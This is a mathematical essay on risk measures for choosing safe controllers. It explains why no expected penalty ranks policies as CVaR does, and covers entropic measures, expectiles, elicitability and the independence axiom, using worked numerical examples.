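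Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove convergence for a related approach. Their algorithm estimates the whole distribution of the loss on a fixed grid of values and computes the gradient of CVaR from it. In a finite number of steps, it reaches a stationary point of the approximate problem, where the gradient is close to zero. In a small test with an agent walking along a cliff, it needed far fewer samples than a method that estimates the gradient directly from runs. But a stationary point need not be the best policy. In the example where the failure probability is the only parameter, A is a stationary point because small changes in that probability do not change its CVaR.

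## Why no fixed penalty ranks policies as CVaR does

A hinge penalty with the right threshold finds the policy with the lowest CVaR, but the right threshold depends on the problem. A penalty that ranked every pair of policies as CVaR does would work in all problems, but one example with B and C proves that no such penalty exists.

### A shared risk that reverses a ranking

Suppose B and C are alternative controllers for the same machine. In 4% of runs, an earthquake destroys the machine before the controller acts, causing a loss of 100. The other 96% of runs go as before. B then loses 100 with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496, and its CVaR at 5% is 99.2. C loses 100 with probability 0.04 and 30 with probability 0.048. Its worst 5% of runs are the 4% with earthquakes and another 1% in which it loses 30, so its CVaR is (4 × 100 + 1 × 30)/5 = 86. C now has the lower CVaR, although B had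 the lower one without earthquakes, 20 against 30.

An expected penalty cannot reverse its ranking in this way. Whatever φ is, the earthquakes turn E[φ(X)] into

0.04·φ(100) + 0.96·E[φ(X)].

The first term is the same for both controllers, and multiplying by 0.96 does not change which of two numbers is larger. A penalty that ranks B ahead of C without earthquakes must also do so with them, so its ranking differs from CVaR's in one of the two cases. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the general proof, in which any third distribution can replace the earthquake and any proportion can replace 4%.

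| What happens in 4% of runs | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Expected squared loss of B | Expected squared loss of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing unusual | 20 | 30 | 100 | 45 |
| A harmless interruption | 19.2 | 28.8 | 96 | 43.2 |
| An earthquake | 99.2 | 86 | 496 | 443.2 |

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows where the reversal comes from. Each hinge penalty is an ordinary penalty, so adding earthquakes doesn't change how it ranks B and C. With a threshold of 0, B scores better than C both with and without earthquakes, and with a threshold of 30, C scores better than B in both cases. CVaR takes each policy's lowest score over all thresholds. For B, that is always the score at 0. For C, the thresholds 0 and 30 give the same score without earthquakes, but with earthquakes the threshold of 30 gives a lower score, 86 instead of 108.8.

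Earthquakes make up four fifths of the worst 5% of runs, so the other runs in that tail are only 1% of all runs. CVaR in effect compares the controllers over the worst 1.04% of the runs they control, and at that tail fraction B is worse than C. The ranking of B and C reverses once the probability of an earthquake exceeds 1/58, or about 1.7%. If that probability is 5% or more, the tail contains only earthquakes and every controller that never loses more than 100 has a CVaR of exactly 100, so CVaR can't help the designer choose among A, B and C.

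The argument also works without catastrophes. Compare D, which always loses 9, with a controller that loses 10 in 5% of its runs and nothing otherwise. Their CVaRs at 5% are 9 and 10. Now suppose an operator switches the machine off in a random half of runs, and those runs cause no harm. D's CVaR is still 9, because D loses 9 in the other half. The other controller now loses 10 in only 2.5% of runs, so its CVaR falls to 5, below D's.

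This second example works for every tail fraction α below 1. One compares a sure loss slightly smaller than L with a loss of L that has probability α, and then switches the machine off in half of the runs. (At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, which is itself an expected penalty.)

### Which certainty equivalents are coherent

A more general argument starts from the axioms and covers all coherent measures. Suppose that some coherent measure ρ ranks all losses in the same order as the expected value of a penalty φ. Since ρ assigns c to a sure loss of c, the loss X ties with a sure loss of ρ(X). The two must also tie under the penalty, so φ(ρ(X)) = E[φ(X)], which means that

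ρ(X) = φ⁻¹(E[φ(X)]).

The measure is therefore the penalty's certainty equivalent, which is coherent only if it is translation invariant and positively homogeneous. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017) state in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* that a certainty equivalent is translation invariant essentially only if φ is linear or exponential, and positively homogeneous only if φ is a power function or a logarithm. Only the linear function, a power with exponent 1, meets both conditions, and its certainty equivalent is the mean. So no expected penalty gives the same ranking as CVaR, or as any other coherent measure except the mean.

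For translation invariance, the proof compares φ(x) with the shifted penalty φ(x + c). If the certainty equivalent is translation invariant, both penalties have the same certainty equivalents. They must then be the same function up to a choice of unit and zero point. To see this, take any x between two losses x₀ and x₁, and find the probability p at which a gamble between x₀ and x₁ is exactly as bad as a sure loss of x. This p gives the height of φ at x on a scale from φ(x₀) to φ(x₁), and it is the same for both penalties. So for every c there are numbers a > 0 and b with

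φ(x + c) = a·φ(x) + b for every x.

Differentiating gives φ′(x + c) = a·φ′(x), so a step of length c multiplies the slope by the same factor wherever it begins. Only a constant slope or one proportional to e^(λx) has this property, so φ is linear or exponential.

Multiplying a positive loss by h adds log h to its logarithm, so positive homogeneity is the same condition on a logarithmic scale. φ must therefore be linear or exponential in log x, which makes it a logarithm or a power of x.

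These proofs require φ to be continuous and strictly increasing, and the property to hold for gambles between any two losses at any probability. φ need not be smooth, because an increasing function has a slope at almost every point and, by the equation above, a slope at one point implies a slope at every other. If φ gives the same ranking as a coherent measure, it must be continuous and strictly increasing. A flat stretch would make two different sure losses tie, and a jump would leave some gambles not tied with any sure loss, neither of which can happen under a coherent measure. Only the condition on gambles can fail in practice. For example, the normally distributed portfolios for which squared loss and CVaR agreed on the best choice include no two-outcome gambles.

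The result is much older than the theory of coherent measures. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) cites Gerber's textbook on risk theory for the translation-invariant case. It also cites papers by Nagumo (1930) and de Finetti (1931), who asked which rules for averaging numbers have the form φ⁻¹ of an average of φ. The homogeneous case is in *Inequalities* (1934), by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

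The list of homogeneous penalties is complete only for losses above zero. *Utility-based acceptability indices* (2023) makes the stronger claim that, when outcomes can be positive or negative, only linear utilities have a scale-invariant certainty equivalent. A penalty that counts each unit of harm as 1 and each unit of benefit as one half is a counterexample, since doubling every outcome doubles every penalty. However, this penalty is not translation invariant, because its slope still changes at zero when the losses shift, so the counterexample does not affect the conclusion about coherence.

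The logarithm fails for controllers that are sometimes harmless, because log 0 is minus infinity and even one harmless run in a million would bring the certainty equivalent down to 0. For losses that are never negative, powers with an exponent above 1 have certainty equivalents that are monotone, homogeneous and, by Minkowski's inequality, subadditive, so they violate only translation invariance. The exponential penalty's certainty equivalent is translation invariant, but it does not double when the losses double, as its values for B show.

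| Measure | B | B with a sure loss of 10 added | B with all losses doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Certainty equivalent, squared penalty | 10 | 14.8 | 20 |
| Certainty equivalent, exponential penalty (λ = 0.05) | 18 | 28 | 108 |
| CVaR at 5% | 20 | 30 | 40 |

### The entropic measure

The certainty equivalent of the exponential penalty, (1/λ)·log E[e^(λX)], is the entropic risk measure. As described earlier, it is the maximum, over reweighted probabilities, of the average loss minus a term that grows as those probabilities move away from the original ones. It is a convex risk measure, but it is not coherent because it is not homogeneous.

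Doubling B's losses raises its value from 18 to 108 because the charge for given probabilities does not grow with the losses. In the worst case for the original B, the failure probability is 0.60, the average loss is 60 and the charge is 42. Doubling the losses raises that average to 120 but leaves the charge at 42, so the value is at least 120 − 42 = 78. The worst case also shifts to a failure probability above 0.99, which raises the value to 108. The measure therefore violates subadditivity, because B's loss and an identical copy of it have a combined value of 108, while their separate values sum to 36.

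A designer who considers 200 deaths more than twice as bad as 100 may want this behaviour, but it also makes her ranking depend on the unit of harm. At λ = 0.05, the entropic measure is 18.1 for B and 3.2 for C, so C ranks better. If she counts harm in units five times as large without adjusting λ, the losses become 20 and 6, the values become 0.341 and 0.347, and B ranks better. She can correct for the change of unit by multiplying λ by 5. If the harms themselves become five times smaller, she has no reason to change λ, and B does rank better under her penalty.

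Kupper and Schachermayer show that the entropic measure is coherent only in the limits. As λ approaches 0 it becomes the mean, and as λ grows without bound it becomes the worst possible loss. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, call the entropic measure a canonical example of a coherent one, which is not true under the four axioms.)

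Combining the two methods, by taking the highest expected penalty over a set of reweighted distributions instead of a single expectation, does not enlarge the choice of penalties the theorem allows. Laeven and Stadje (2011) prove in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* that, under technical conditions, the certainty equivalent of such a worst case is translation invariant only if the penalty is linear or exponential.

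The combination is still useful. With CVaR's risk envelope and an exponential penalty, it becomes

(1/λ)·log CVaR_α(e^(λX)).

Laeven and Stadje recommend this measure for someone who cares about the tail and distrusts the model of it. At α = 5% and λ = 0.05, its value is 10 for A, 68 for B and 30 for C. A and C have the same values as under CVaR because the runs in each policy's worst 5% are all equally bad. B's worst 5% mixes failures with harmless runs, and the exponential penalty gives the failures more weight, which puts B last.

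### The case for independence

The earthquake example also raises the question of which ranking is right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms ranks risky options by the expected value of some function. Under the independence axiom, if P is better than Q, then P is still better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. CVaR violates only this axiom. It satisfies the others because it gives a complete and consistent ranking and varies continuously with the mixing proportion.

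The example illustrates the argument for the axiom. If an earthquake happens, B and C are equally bad. If not, B is better by the designer's own measure, so switching to C gives her the controller she likes less in every run where the choice makes a difference. Paul Samuelson gave a related defence in the 1950s. Goods consumed together can make each other more or less valuable, but two outcomes of a gamble never occur together, so neither should affect the value of the other.

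Someone who uses CVaR can reject the step from "B is better in a world without earthquakes" to "B is better in the runs without one". She cares about the worst 5% of all runs, and earthquakes change which runs those are. With only 1% of room left in the tail, she judges the controllers by a stricter standard, and C does better by it. This makes her choice consistent, but it doesn't explain why a building collapsing in some other run should make her stricter about this one.

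The best explanation is that the outcomes sometimes do occur together. If a company operates 10,000 copies of the machine in different regions, earthquakes and controller failures happen in the same year and compete for the same repair crews. But the company's loss is the total harm to the fleet, including harm from delayed repairs. Once the designer measures that total, Samuelson's argument applies again to its possible values.

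In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles. The two options in each pair share an outcome, and only that shared outcome changes from one pair to the other. Many people reverse their choice when it changes. Leonard Savage, who based his decision theory on a version of independence, reversed his choice too at first, but on reflection decided that he had made a mistake. The reversals show that the axiom describes people's choices poorly, but Savage's change of mind suggests that they may not be evidence against it as a standard for how to choose.

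### Losses that come on top

Shared risks are sure to leave an expected penalty's ranking unchanged only when the shared loss replaces the loss from the controller's run. If it is added to the controller's own loss, most penalties can reverse their ranking too. For example, B has an expected squared loss of 100 and C has 45, so C is better. If every run causes a further loss of 60, whichever controller is in use, the figures become 3,820 for B and 3,825 for C, and B is better. Squaring gives each additional unit of loss more weight when the loss is already large, so C's higher mean loss matters more.

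Adding a sure loss to every policy doesn't change how CVaR ranks them, because CVaR is translation invariant, but adding an uncertain loss can. If an independent accident adds a loss of 100 in 4% of runs, CVaR at 5% rises to 100 for B and 87.2 for C, and the ranking reverses almost exactly as it did with the earthquake.

Among expected-utility rules, only the linear and exponential ones always rank two options the same way after the same independent risk is added to both. Mu and colleagues study this kind of invariance without assuming expected utility. They require a measure to depend only on the distribution of the loss, assign c to a sure loss of c, be monotone, and be additive over independent losses. Every such measure is a weighted average of entropic measures with different values of λ, including the limiting cases.

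This affects organisations that divide up their decisions. Suppose two teams each choose a controller for a separate part of a plant, from the same two options. The steady controller loses 5 in 99.8% of runs and 15 in the other 0.2%. The erratic controller loses 10 in 5% of runs and nothing in the rest. Their CVaRs at 5% are 5.4 and 10, so each team chooses the steady one. If the two parts fail independently, the totals for the plant are as follows.

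| Total loss of the plant | Two steady controllers | Two erratic controllers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10 | 100% of runs | 9.75% of runs |
| At least 20 | 0.40% of runs | 0.25% of runs |
| 30 | 0.0004% of runs | never |

The teams chose the plant that is worse at every level of harm. A single team applying CVaR to the whole plant would have avoided this, since the steady pair scores 10.8 and the erratic pair 10.5. Mu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, teams choosing separately can always avoid such results only if both use the same weighted average of entropic measures. The theorem is therefore an equally strong objection to separate teams using CVaR or the squared penalty.

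### Yaari's dual theory

Menahem Yaari rejected independence in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), objecting that expected utility uses one function to represent both how much a larger outcome matters and how much a person dislikes uncertainty. Suppose that X is the number of people injured, and that the designer considers every injury equally bad, so 100 injuries are ten times as bad as 10. Her penalty must then be linear, and A and B tie because they have the same mean. If she still prefers A because its failures injure fewer people at once, no penalty can represent both of her views.

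A defender of expected utility can reply that φ is meant only to summarise choices between gambles, not to measure how bad an injury is. On this view, a person who prefers A to B has a convex φ by definition. The reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it can no longer choose a penalty in the most natural way, by asking how much worse one harm is than another.

Yaari's alternative is to mix losses instead of probabilities. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, use David Schmeidler's form of this idea, called comonotonic independence. Two losses are comonotonic if no change of outcome raises one and lowers the other. The axiom requires that if losses X, Y and Z are pairwise comonotonic and X has a lower risk than Y, then averaging X and Y with Z in the same proportion keeps that order. Together with monotonicity, law invariance, a continuity condition and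 a rule for sure losses, this axiom leads to the measures that distort the probability of exceeding each level of loss, which include VaR, CVaR and all spectral measures.

The restriction to comonotonic losses allows a measure to reward diversification. Suppose that X and Y each lose 10 in 5% of runs, never in the same run, and that Z loses 10 exactly when Y does. X and Y both have a CVaR of 10. An equal average of X and Z loses 5 in 10% of runs and has a CVaR of 5, while an equal average of Y and Z is the same as Y and has a CVaR of 10. Averaging with Z spreads the harm over more runs for X but not for Y, so a measure that rewards diversification has to score the two averages differently.

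Yaari's theory has the opposite oddity to expected utility. Its measure is linear in the size of the losses, so it cannot represent the view that large harms are disproportionately bad. Kou and Peng construct a series of distributions that all have the same CVaR, even though the largest loss grows without limit as its probability shrinks. Denuit, Dhaene and colleagues (2006) make this criticism more generally in *Risk measurement with equivalent utility principles*. They argue that most risk measures in financial mathematics correspond to a linear utility, and that this restricts their use.

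### Buchak and her critics

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak gives each attitude its own function. For penalties that are never negative, the loss version of her risk-weighted expected utility is

∫ g(P(φ(X) > y)) dy, taken over all y ≥ 0,

where φ measures how bad each harm is and g expresses the attitude to risk. With g(s) = s this is the expected penalty, and with a linear φ it is Yaari's measure. If g is CVaR's distortion at 5% and φ is the square, the values are 100 for A, 2,000 for B and 900 for C. Both functions now penalize B, and it comes last.

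Buchak argues that a person's goals do not determine how they should trade a better worst case against a better average. The minimum and the spread are features of a whole gamble, so an expected penalty, which adds up contributions from single outcomes, cannot give them any weight of their own. On Buchak's view, a rational person may give them such weight, so the independence axiom is too strong a requirement for rationality.

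If the argument succeeds, it permits a concern for the tail without singling out CVaR. It also gives some reason to avoid pure CVaR, which ignores everything outside the tail. A has a CVaR of 10, and so does a controller that loses 10 in every run. Anyone with a sensible attitude to risk would prefer A, which does no harm in 90% of its runs and never loses more than 10. The mixture of CVaR and the mean also ranks A above the other controller.

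Richard Pettigrew (2015) replied that expected utility can accommodate all of the preferences that Buchak's theory can, if one describes outcomes in enough detail. A loss of 30 under a safe policy and a loss of 30 under a reckless one can count as different outcomes with different penalties. This is correct, but the penalty then depends on the policy as well as the harm, as Pichler's penalty for spectral measures already does. A designer who wants to fix φ before she knows which policies are available cannot use such a penalty.

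Others object that giving up independence leads to bad plans when decisions come in sequence. Rachael Briggs made this objection to Buchak's theory in 2015, and Kupper and Schachermayer note that Machina and others had found such inconsistencies earlier, at least when people do not update their preferences adequately.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017) ask how much of the world a gamble should include. The examples that make Buchak's theory attractive are small, like a single choice between two lotteries, but the theory applies to everything that could happen to a person. They argue that at this scale, the cautious choices that motivated the theory may no longer follow from it.

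An independent background loss can reverse how CVaR ranks two controllers. Taken alone, D is better than A at the 5% level, with a CVaR of 9 against 10. But if the background loss is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, D adds 9 to its CVaR and A adds only about 1.1, barely more than A's mean of 1, so A is now much better. This happens because the worst 5% of totals are mostly runs with a large background loss, and A fails in only slightly more than 10% of those. With a large enough independent background, CVaR ranks controllers almost exactly as the mean does.

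A designer can answer that she is responsible only for the harm her controller causes, and leave the background out. Regulators who license a single product do the same. She must then decide where that harm ends before she calculates CVaR, because a wider boundary can change the result even if it adds only losses that no controller can influence. The boundary would not matter with the entropic measure if the other losses were independent of the controller's. At λ = 0.05, A adds 1.3 and D adds 9 whether or not she includes the background.

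## Penalty limits and the one coherent family they produce

A safety team that only approves or rejects policies can set a limit on the expected penalty and reject every policy above it, without needing a penalty that ranks policies as CVaR does. Such a limit also defines a risk measure in units of harm, and for one family of penalties this measure is coherent. CVaR is not one of the measures this family produces, and no limit on an expected penalty leads to the same decisions as a limit on CVaR.

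### From a limit to a risk measure

Suppose the team approves a loss X if E[φ(X)] is within some limit. Subtracting the limit from the penalty gives a function ℓ that is negative for mild losses and positive for severe ones, and the team approves X if E[ℓ(X)] ≤ 0. The risk of X is then the smallest amount that the team would have to subtract from every outcome to make the loss acceptable:

ρ(X) = the smallest m for which E[ℓ(X − m)] ≤ 0.

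One can think of m as a sure benefit that the controller would have to bring in every run to be approved. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied introduced these measures in 2002 as shortfall risk measures. (CVaR is not one of them, although it is also called "expected shortfall".) *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) notes that the measure is at most 0 exactly when the expected penalty is at most 0, so the same losses pass both tests.

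*Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* (Weber, 2003) shows that several familiar measures have this form. The penalty ℓ(z) = z gives the mean, and an exponential penalty gives the entropic measure. A penalty of 1 for any loss above zero, with a limit of α, gives VaR, the smallest m for which P(X > m) ≤ α. A team that cares more about severity could square the excess and set a limit of 10. The risk is then the smallest m for which E[((X − m)₊)²] ≤ 10. This gives A a risk of 0, because its expected squared loss is exactly 10. The risk is 15.9 for C and 68.4 for B.

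Every shortfall measure is monotone and translation invariant. Weber proves that it is also convex exactly when ℓ is convex. Convexity of the measure means that the risk of the average of two losses is never more than the average of their risks. The penalty behind VaR jumps from 0 to 1, so neither it nor VaR is convex. The squared excess is convex, but its measure is not positively homogeneous, because doubling A's losses raises its risk from 0 to 10 instead of leaving it at 0.

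### Why coherence allows only two slopes

A coherent measure assigns 0 to a loss of 0, so ℓ must cross zero at 0, and the level m is the break-even point. Now consider a gamble that loses u with probability p and brings a benefit of v otherwise, and choose p so that the expected penalty is zero:

p·ℓ(u) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−v) = 0.

The gamble has a risk of 0. By positive homogeneity, multiplying u and v by any h > 0 must leave the risk at 0, so the same p must also balance ℓ(hu) against ℓ(−hv). It follows that

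ℓ(hu)/ℓ(u) = ℓ(−hv)/ℓ(−v).

The two sides share only the variable h, so multiplying an outcome by h multiplies its penalty by a factor that depends only on h and is the same for losses and benefits. The only increasing functions with this property are powers, so ℓ(u) = c·uʳ above zero and ℓ(−v) = −d·vʳ below it, with the same exponent r.

Subadditivity requires ℓ to be convex, which is possible above zero only if r ≥ 1 and below zero only if r ≤ 1, so r = 1. The penalty therefore has a constant slope c above break-even and a constant slope d below it, and convexity at the kink requires c ≥ d. Weber proved this result differently.

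The exponent 2 illustrates the problem with steeper penalties. Under homogeneity, a team that squares excesses must also square benefits, which gives one very good day more credit than two fairly good ones. Suppose three kinds of day are equally likely. One fault causes losses of 4, 2 and 0 on them, and another causes losses of 4, 0 and 2. Each fault has a risk of 2 under this penalty, but a system with both loses 8, 2 and 2 and has a risk of about 4.5, which is more than the two separate risks combined.

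The argument assumes that d is above 0. If d were 0, the penalty would be the hinge penalty. Good outcomes would not offset bad ones, so any chance of a loss above m would make the expected penalty positive. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) notes that the measure would then be the worst possible loss. The hinge penalty gives CVaR when one minimises over its threshold instead of setting a limit of zero.

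### Expectiles

Only the ratio of the slopes, k = c/d, affects the measure. The break-even level is the m at which

k·E[(X − m)₊] = E[(m − X)₊].

This number is the expectile, which Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in statistics in 1987. At k = 1 it is the mean. For a controller that loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, solving the equation gives

m = k·p·L / (1 + (k − 1)·p).

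With k = 19, the expectile is about 6.8 for A, 16.1 for B and 15 for C. The value for C is easy to check. C fails in 5% of runs, which are each 15 above the expectile, and is harmless in the other 95%, which are each 15 below it. The two sides balance when the excess is weighted by 19, because 19 × 0.05 = 0.95.

The expectile is coherent, so it has a risk envelope. Delbaen (2013), in *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*, describes the envelope as the set of densities whose largest value is at most k times their smallest. To see why, let q be a density between a and ka for some a > 0, and let m be the expectile. Then

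E[q·(X − m)] ≤ ka·E[(X − m)₊] − a·E[(m − X)₊] = 0,

so E[qX] ≤ m. The two sides are equal if q is ka wherever the loss exceeds m and a everywhere else.

| Controller | Density on failures | Density on harmless runs | Expectile, k = 19 | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6.8 | 0.36 | 6.8 | 10 |
| B | 16.1 | 0.85 | 16.1 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 0.53 | 15 | 30 |

The expectile ranks B last, as expected squared loss does, while CVaR at 5% ranks C last. CVaR's envelope allows failures to become up to 20 times as likely for both B and C. The expectile's envelope limits how much more failures can be reweighted than harmless runs, so the probability of common failures cannot rise by as large a factor as that of rare ones. C fails five times as often as B, so its failures become only 10 times as likely under the expectile.

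*Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (Drapeau and Tadese, 2019) gives another way to understand the order. It shows that an expectile is always a mixture of the mean and one CVaR, whose tail fraction is the share of runs worse than the expectile (if no outcome equals it exactly). For B, the mixture is 85% mean and 15% CVaR at 1%. For C, it is 53% mean and 47% CVaR at 5%. B's failures fill its whole 1% tail, whereas CVaR at 5% averages them with harmless runs. The tail fraction and the proportions vary with the policy, so for k above 1 the expectile is not a spectral measure.

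The expectile also gives some weight to every outcome, because every density in its envelope is positive everywhere. A has the same CVaR as a controller that loses 10 in every run, but A's expectile is 6.8 and the other controller's is 10.

### A coin flip between two acceptable policies

B has a CVaR of 20 at the 5% level, and so does a controller that always loses 20. Suppose that an operator flips a coin before each run to decide which of the two to use. The machine then loses 100 in 0.5% of runs and 20 in 50% of them, so its CVaR is

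(0.5 × 100 + 4.5 × 20)/5 = 28.

Under a CVaR limit of 20, the team approves each controller but must reject a coin flip between them, because the coin flip replaces the harmless runs in B's tail with losses of 20. If the operator uses B in 95% of runs and the other controller in the rest, CVaR rises to 35.2.

A limit on an expected penalty cannot produce these results. If both controllers have expected penalties within the limit, so does the coin flip, because its expected penalty is the average of theirs. Therefore, no penalty function φ makes an expected-penalty limit allow exactly the same policies as a CVaR limit of 20. Weber gives a counterexample for every tail fraction between 0 and 1.

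In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the best threshold is 0 for B and 20 for the sure loss, but the coin flip must use a single threshold for both. The CVaR of a random choice is therefore never below the average of the separate CVaRs, so a random choice between two rejected policies is also rejected.

Weber's interest in such mixtures came from decisions over time. A regulator might refuse the run before the coin is tossed, even though they would approve it afterwards whichever way the coin landed. "Why should we reject a position today, if we accept it tomorrow anyway?" Weber asks. He shows that, under weak conditions, a convex measure is a shortfall measure if it avoids both this inconsistency and the corresponding one for rejections.

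The expectile avoids it. A coin flip between B and a sure loss equal to B's expectile, 16.1, also has an expectile of 16.1. Delbaen and colleagues point out that decision theorists call this property betweenness and treat it as a weaker form of the independence axiom. Betweenness does not prevent a shared risk from changing a ranking. If an operator switches the machine off in a random half of runs, the expectile falls to 8.7 for B and 9.8 for C, so B becomes the better policy. The ranking can change because each expectile has its own break-even level, which differs between the policies being compared.

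A team could still use an expectile limit as a cautious substitute for a CVaR limit. The expectile's envelope at k = 19 contains the density that is 10 on the worst 5% of outcomes and 10/19 on the rest. For losses that are never negative, the expectile is therefore at least half of CVaR at 5%, and for C it is exactly half. An expectile limit of 10 guarantees that CVaR is at most 20, but it also rules out B, which would meet a CVaR limit of 20. Drapeau and Tadese's more general bounds imply that this expectile never exceeds CVaR at 5%, so a limit of 20 on the expectile would be more lenient than a limit of 20 on CVaR.

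### Elicitability

Suppose two testers estimate the risk of a controller before a team deploys it, and the team wants to use the later runs to decide whose estimate was better. The team needs a scoring function S(x, y), which scores an estimate x after a run with loss y, where lower is better. A measure ρ is elicitable if some scoring function has an expected value E[S(x, X)] that is lowest only at x = ρ(X), whatever the distribution of X. With that function, a tester whose estimate is correct will have the lowest average score in the long run.

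Squared error elicits the mean. The expectile minimises the same score with one change, which is to multiply the squared error by k whenever the loss exceeds the estimate. For C and k = 19, the expected score is

0.05 × 19 × (30 − x)² + 0.95 × x² = 0.95 × ((30 − x)² + x²),

which is lowest at x = 15.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula also minimises an expected score, but the minimiser is VaR. CVaR is the lowest expected score, which does not make it elicitable. The coin flip proves that no other scoring function would work. If 20 had the lowest expected score for both B and the sure loss, it would also have the lowest for the coin flip, whose expected score is the average of the other two. But the coin flip has a CVaR of 28. Kent Osband gave the general form of this argument in 1985, and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable. In *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), Ziegel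 extended the result to every spectral measure except the mean.

Expectiles with k ≥ 1 are the only law-invariant coherent measures that are elicitable. Weber supplied much of the proof. He showed that, under regularity conditions, a measure comes from a penalty limit exactly when random choices between acceptable losses are acceptable and random choices between rejected losses are rejected. His two-slope result then covers the coherent case, although Ziegel remarks that he did not connect it with expectiles. Ziegel made the connection and proved the theorem for coherent measures without Weber's regularity conditions, using only losses with two possible values. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) reports that Fabio Bellini and Valeria Bignozzi, without assuming coherence, showed that any monotone, translation-invariant measure that is elicitable under a slightly stronger definition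 is a shortfall measure.

Delbaen and colleagues later removed Weber's conditions for all convex measures by allowing the penalty to be infinite. This admits the worst possible loss as a measure, which handles random choices correctly but is still not elicitable. If a controller loses 100 with some tiny probability and otherwise loses nothing, its worst loss is 100, so for the measure to be elicitable, the estimate 100 would need a better expected score than the estimate 0. As the probability shrinks to zero, 100 would have to score at least as well as 0 even for a controller that never does harm, but for that controller 0 must score strictly better.

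Ziegel warns that a score unsuited to the measure can rank a skilled forecaster below an ignorant one, so CVaR's lack of a valid score is a practical problem. She left open whether testers could be scored on VaR and CVaR together. Brehmer (2017) reports in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that Tobias Fissler and Ziegel have since proved they can. A team using CVaR can therefore compare its testers if each reports both numbers, which makes elicitability a weaker reason to prefer expectiles than it seemed in 2013.

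### Severity above break-even

An expectile with k = 19 weights all units of harm above break-even equally, at 19 times the weight of a unit below it. For losses that are never negative, the expectile cannot exceed 19 times the mean, because no density in its envelope exceeds 19. This limit is clearest when comparing controllers that have the same mean loss but increasingly rare and severe failures.

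| Failure | Mean | Expectile, k = 19 | CVaR at 5% | Risk under the squared-excess limit of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 with probability 0.1 (A) | 1 | 6.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 with probability 0.01 (B) | 1 | 16.1 | 20 | 68 |
| 1,000 with probability 0.001 | 1 | 18.7 | 20 | 900 |
| 10,000 with probability 0.0001 | 1 | 19.0 | 20 | 9,684 |

The last controller's failures are a hundred times as severe as B's, but its expectile is less than a fifth higher. A team that considers one accident with 10,000 deaths far worse than a hundred accidents with 100 deaths each will find this increase too small. The squared-excess limit reflects that view, but only because it is not positively homogeneous.

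## How steep the weighting is and what it guarantees

Squaring is one way to make a penalty grow faster than the harm. A designer can use φ(x) = x^p with any exponent p above 1, and a larger exponent makes the penalty steeper. No exponent makes the expected penalty rank every pair of policies the same way CVaR does, but a steep penalty gives an upper bound on CVaR at every tail fraction.

### The exponent and the tail fraction

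The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100^p for B and 0.05 × 30^p for C, so B ranks better when (100/30)^p is below 5, which holds for p below log 5 / log(10/3), or about 1.34. Under CVaR, B ranks better when the tail fraction α is above 1/30. Raising p or shrinking α far enough therefore puts C ahead of B. The squared penalty (p = 2) ranks C ahead, while CVaR at 5% still ranks B ahead, so in this example the squared penalty weights extreme losses more heavily.

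The p-th root of the expected penalty equals the mean loss at p = 1 and approaches the worst possible loss M as p grows, so power penalties cover the same range as CVaR. The root cannot exceed M, and if losses above M − ε have probability f, it is at least (M − ε)·f^(1/p), which approaches M − ε as p grows. For B, the root is 10 at p = 2, 63 at p = 10 and 91 at p = 50.

Between these extremes, no single exponent p reproduces all of CVaR's rankings. Suppose another controller loses 11 in 6% of its runs. Its CVaR at 5% is 11, so it ranks below A. A power penalty gives the same ranking only if p is above about 5.4, but matching CVaR's ranking of B and C requires p below 1.34. This conflict arises because CVaR at 5% ranks controllers that fail in no more than 5% of their runs by their mean loss, as a power penalty with p = 1 does. If a controller's failures are all equally bad and happen in more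 than 5% of runs, CVaR depends only on their size, as it would with an infinite exponent.

### An upper bound on CVaR

Let φ be a penalty that is never negative, increasing and convex. Let q be the density that attains CVaR for a policy, and let Q be the reweighted distribution. Then

φ(CVaR_α(X)) = φ(E_Q[X]) ≤ E_Q[φ(X)] = E[q·φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(X)]/α.

The first inequality is Jensen's: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The second holds because q never exceeds 1/α and φ is never negative. Applying the inverse of φ gives

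CVaR_α(X) ≤ φ⁻¹( E[φ(X)]/α ).

For power penalties at a tail fraction of 5%, the bounds are as follows.

| Controller | CVaR at 5% | Bound, p = 1 | Bound, p = 2 | Bound, p = 4 | Bound, p = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 20 | 14.1 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 44.7 | 66.9 | 85.1 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A steeper penalty improves the bound for A and worsens it for B. Half of A's failures lie outside its worst 5% of runs. The expected penalty includes these extra failures, which loosens the bound, but taking a higher root reduces their effect. B's tail mixes losses of 100 with harmless runs, and Jensen's inequality is far from exact when φ curves sharply between those two levels of loss. The bound is exact for C because exactly 5% of its runs fail, all equally badly, and the others carry no penalty. In general, the bound is exact if the penalty is a straight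 line over the range of losses in the tail and zero outside it.

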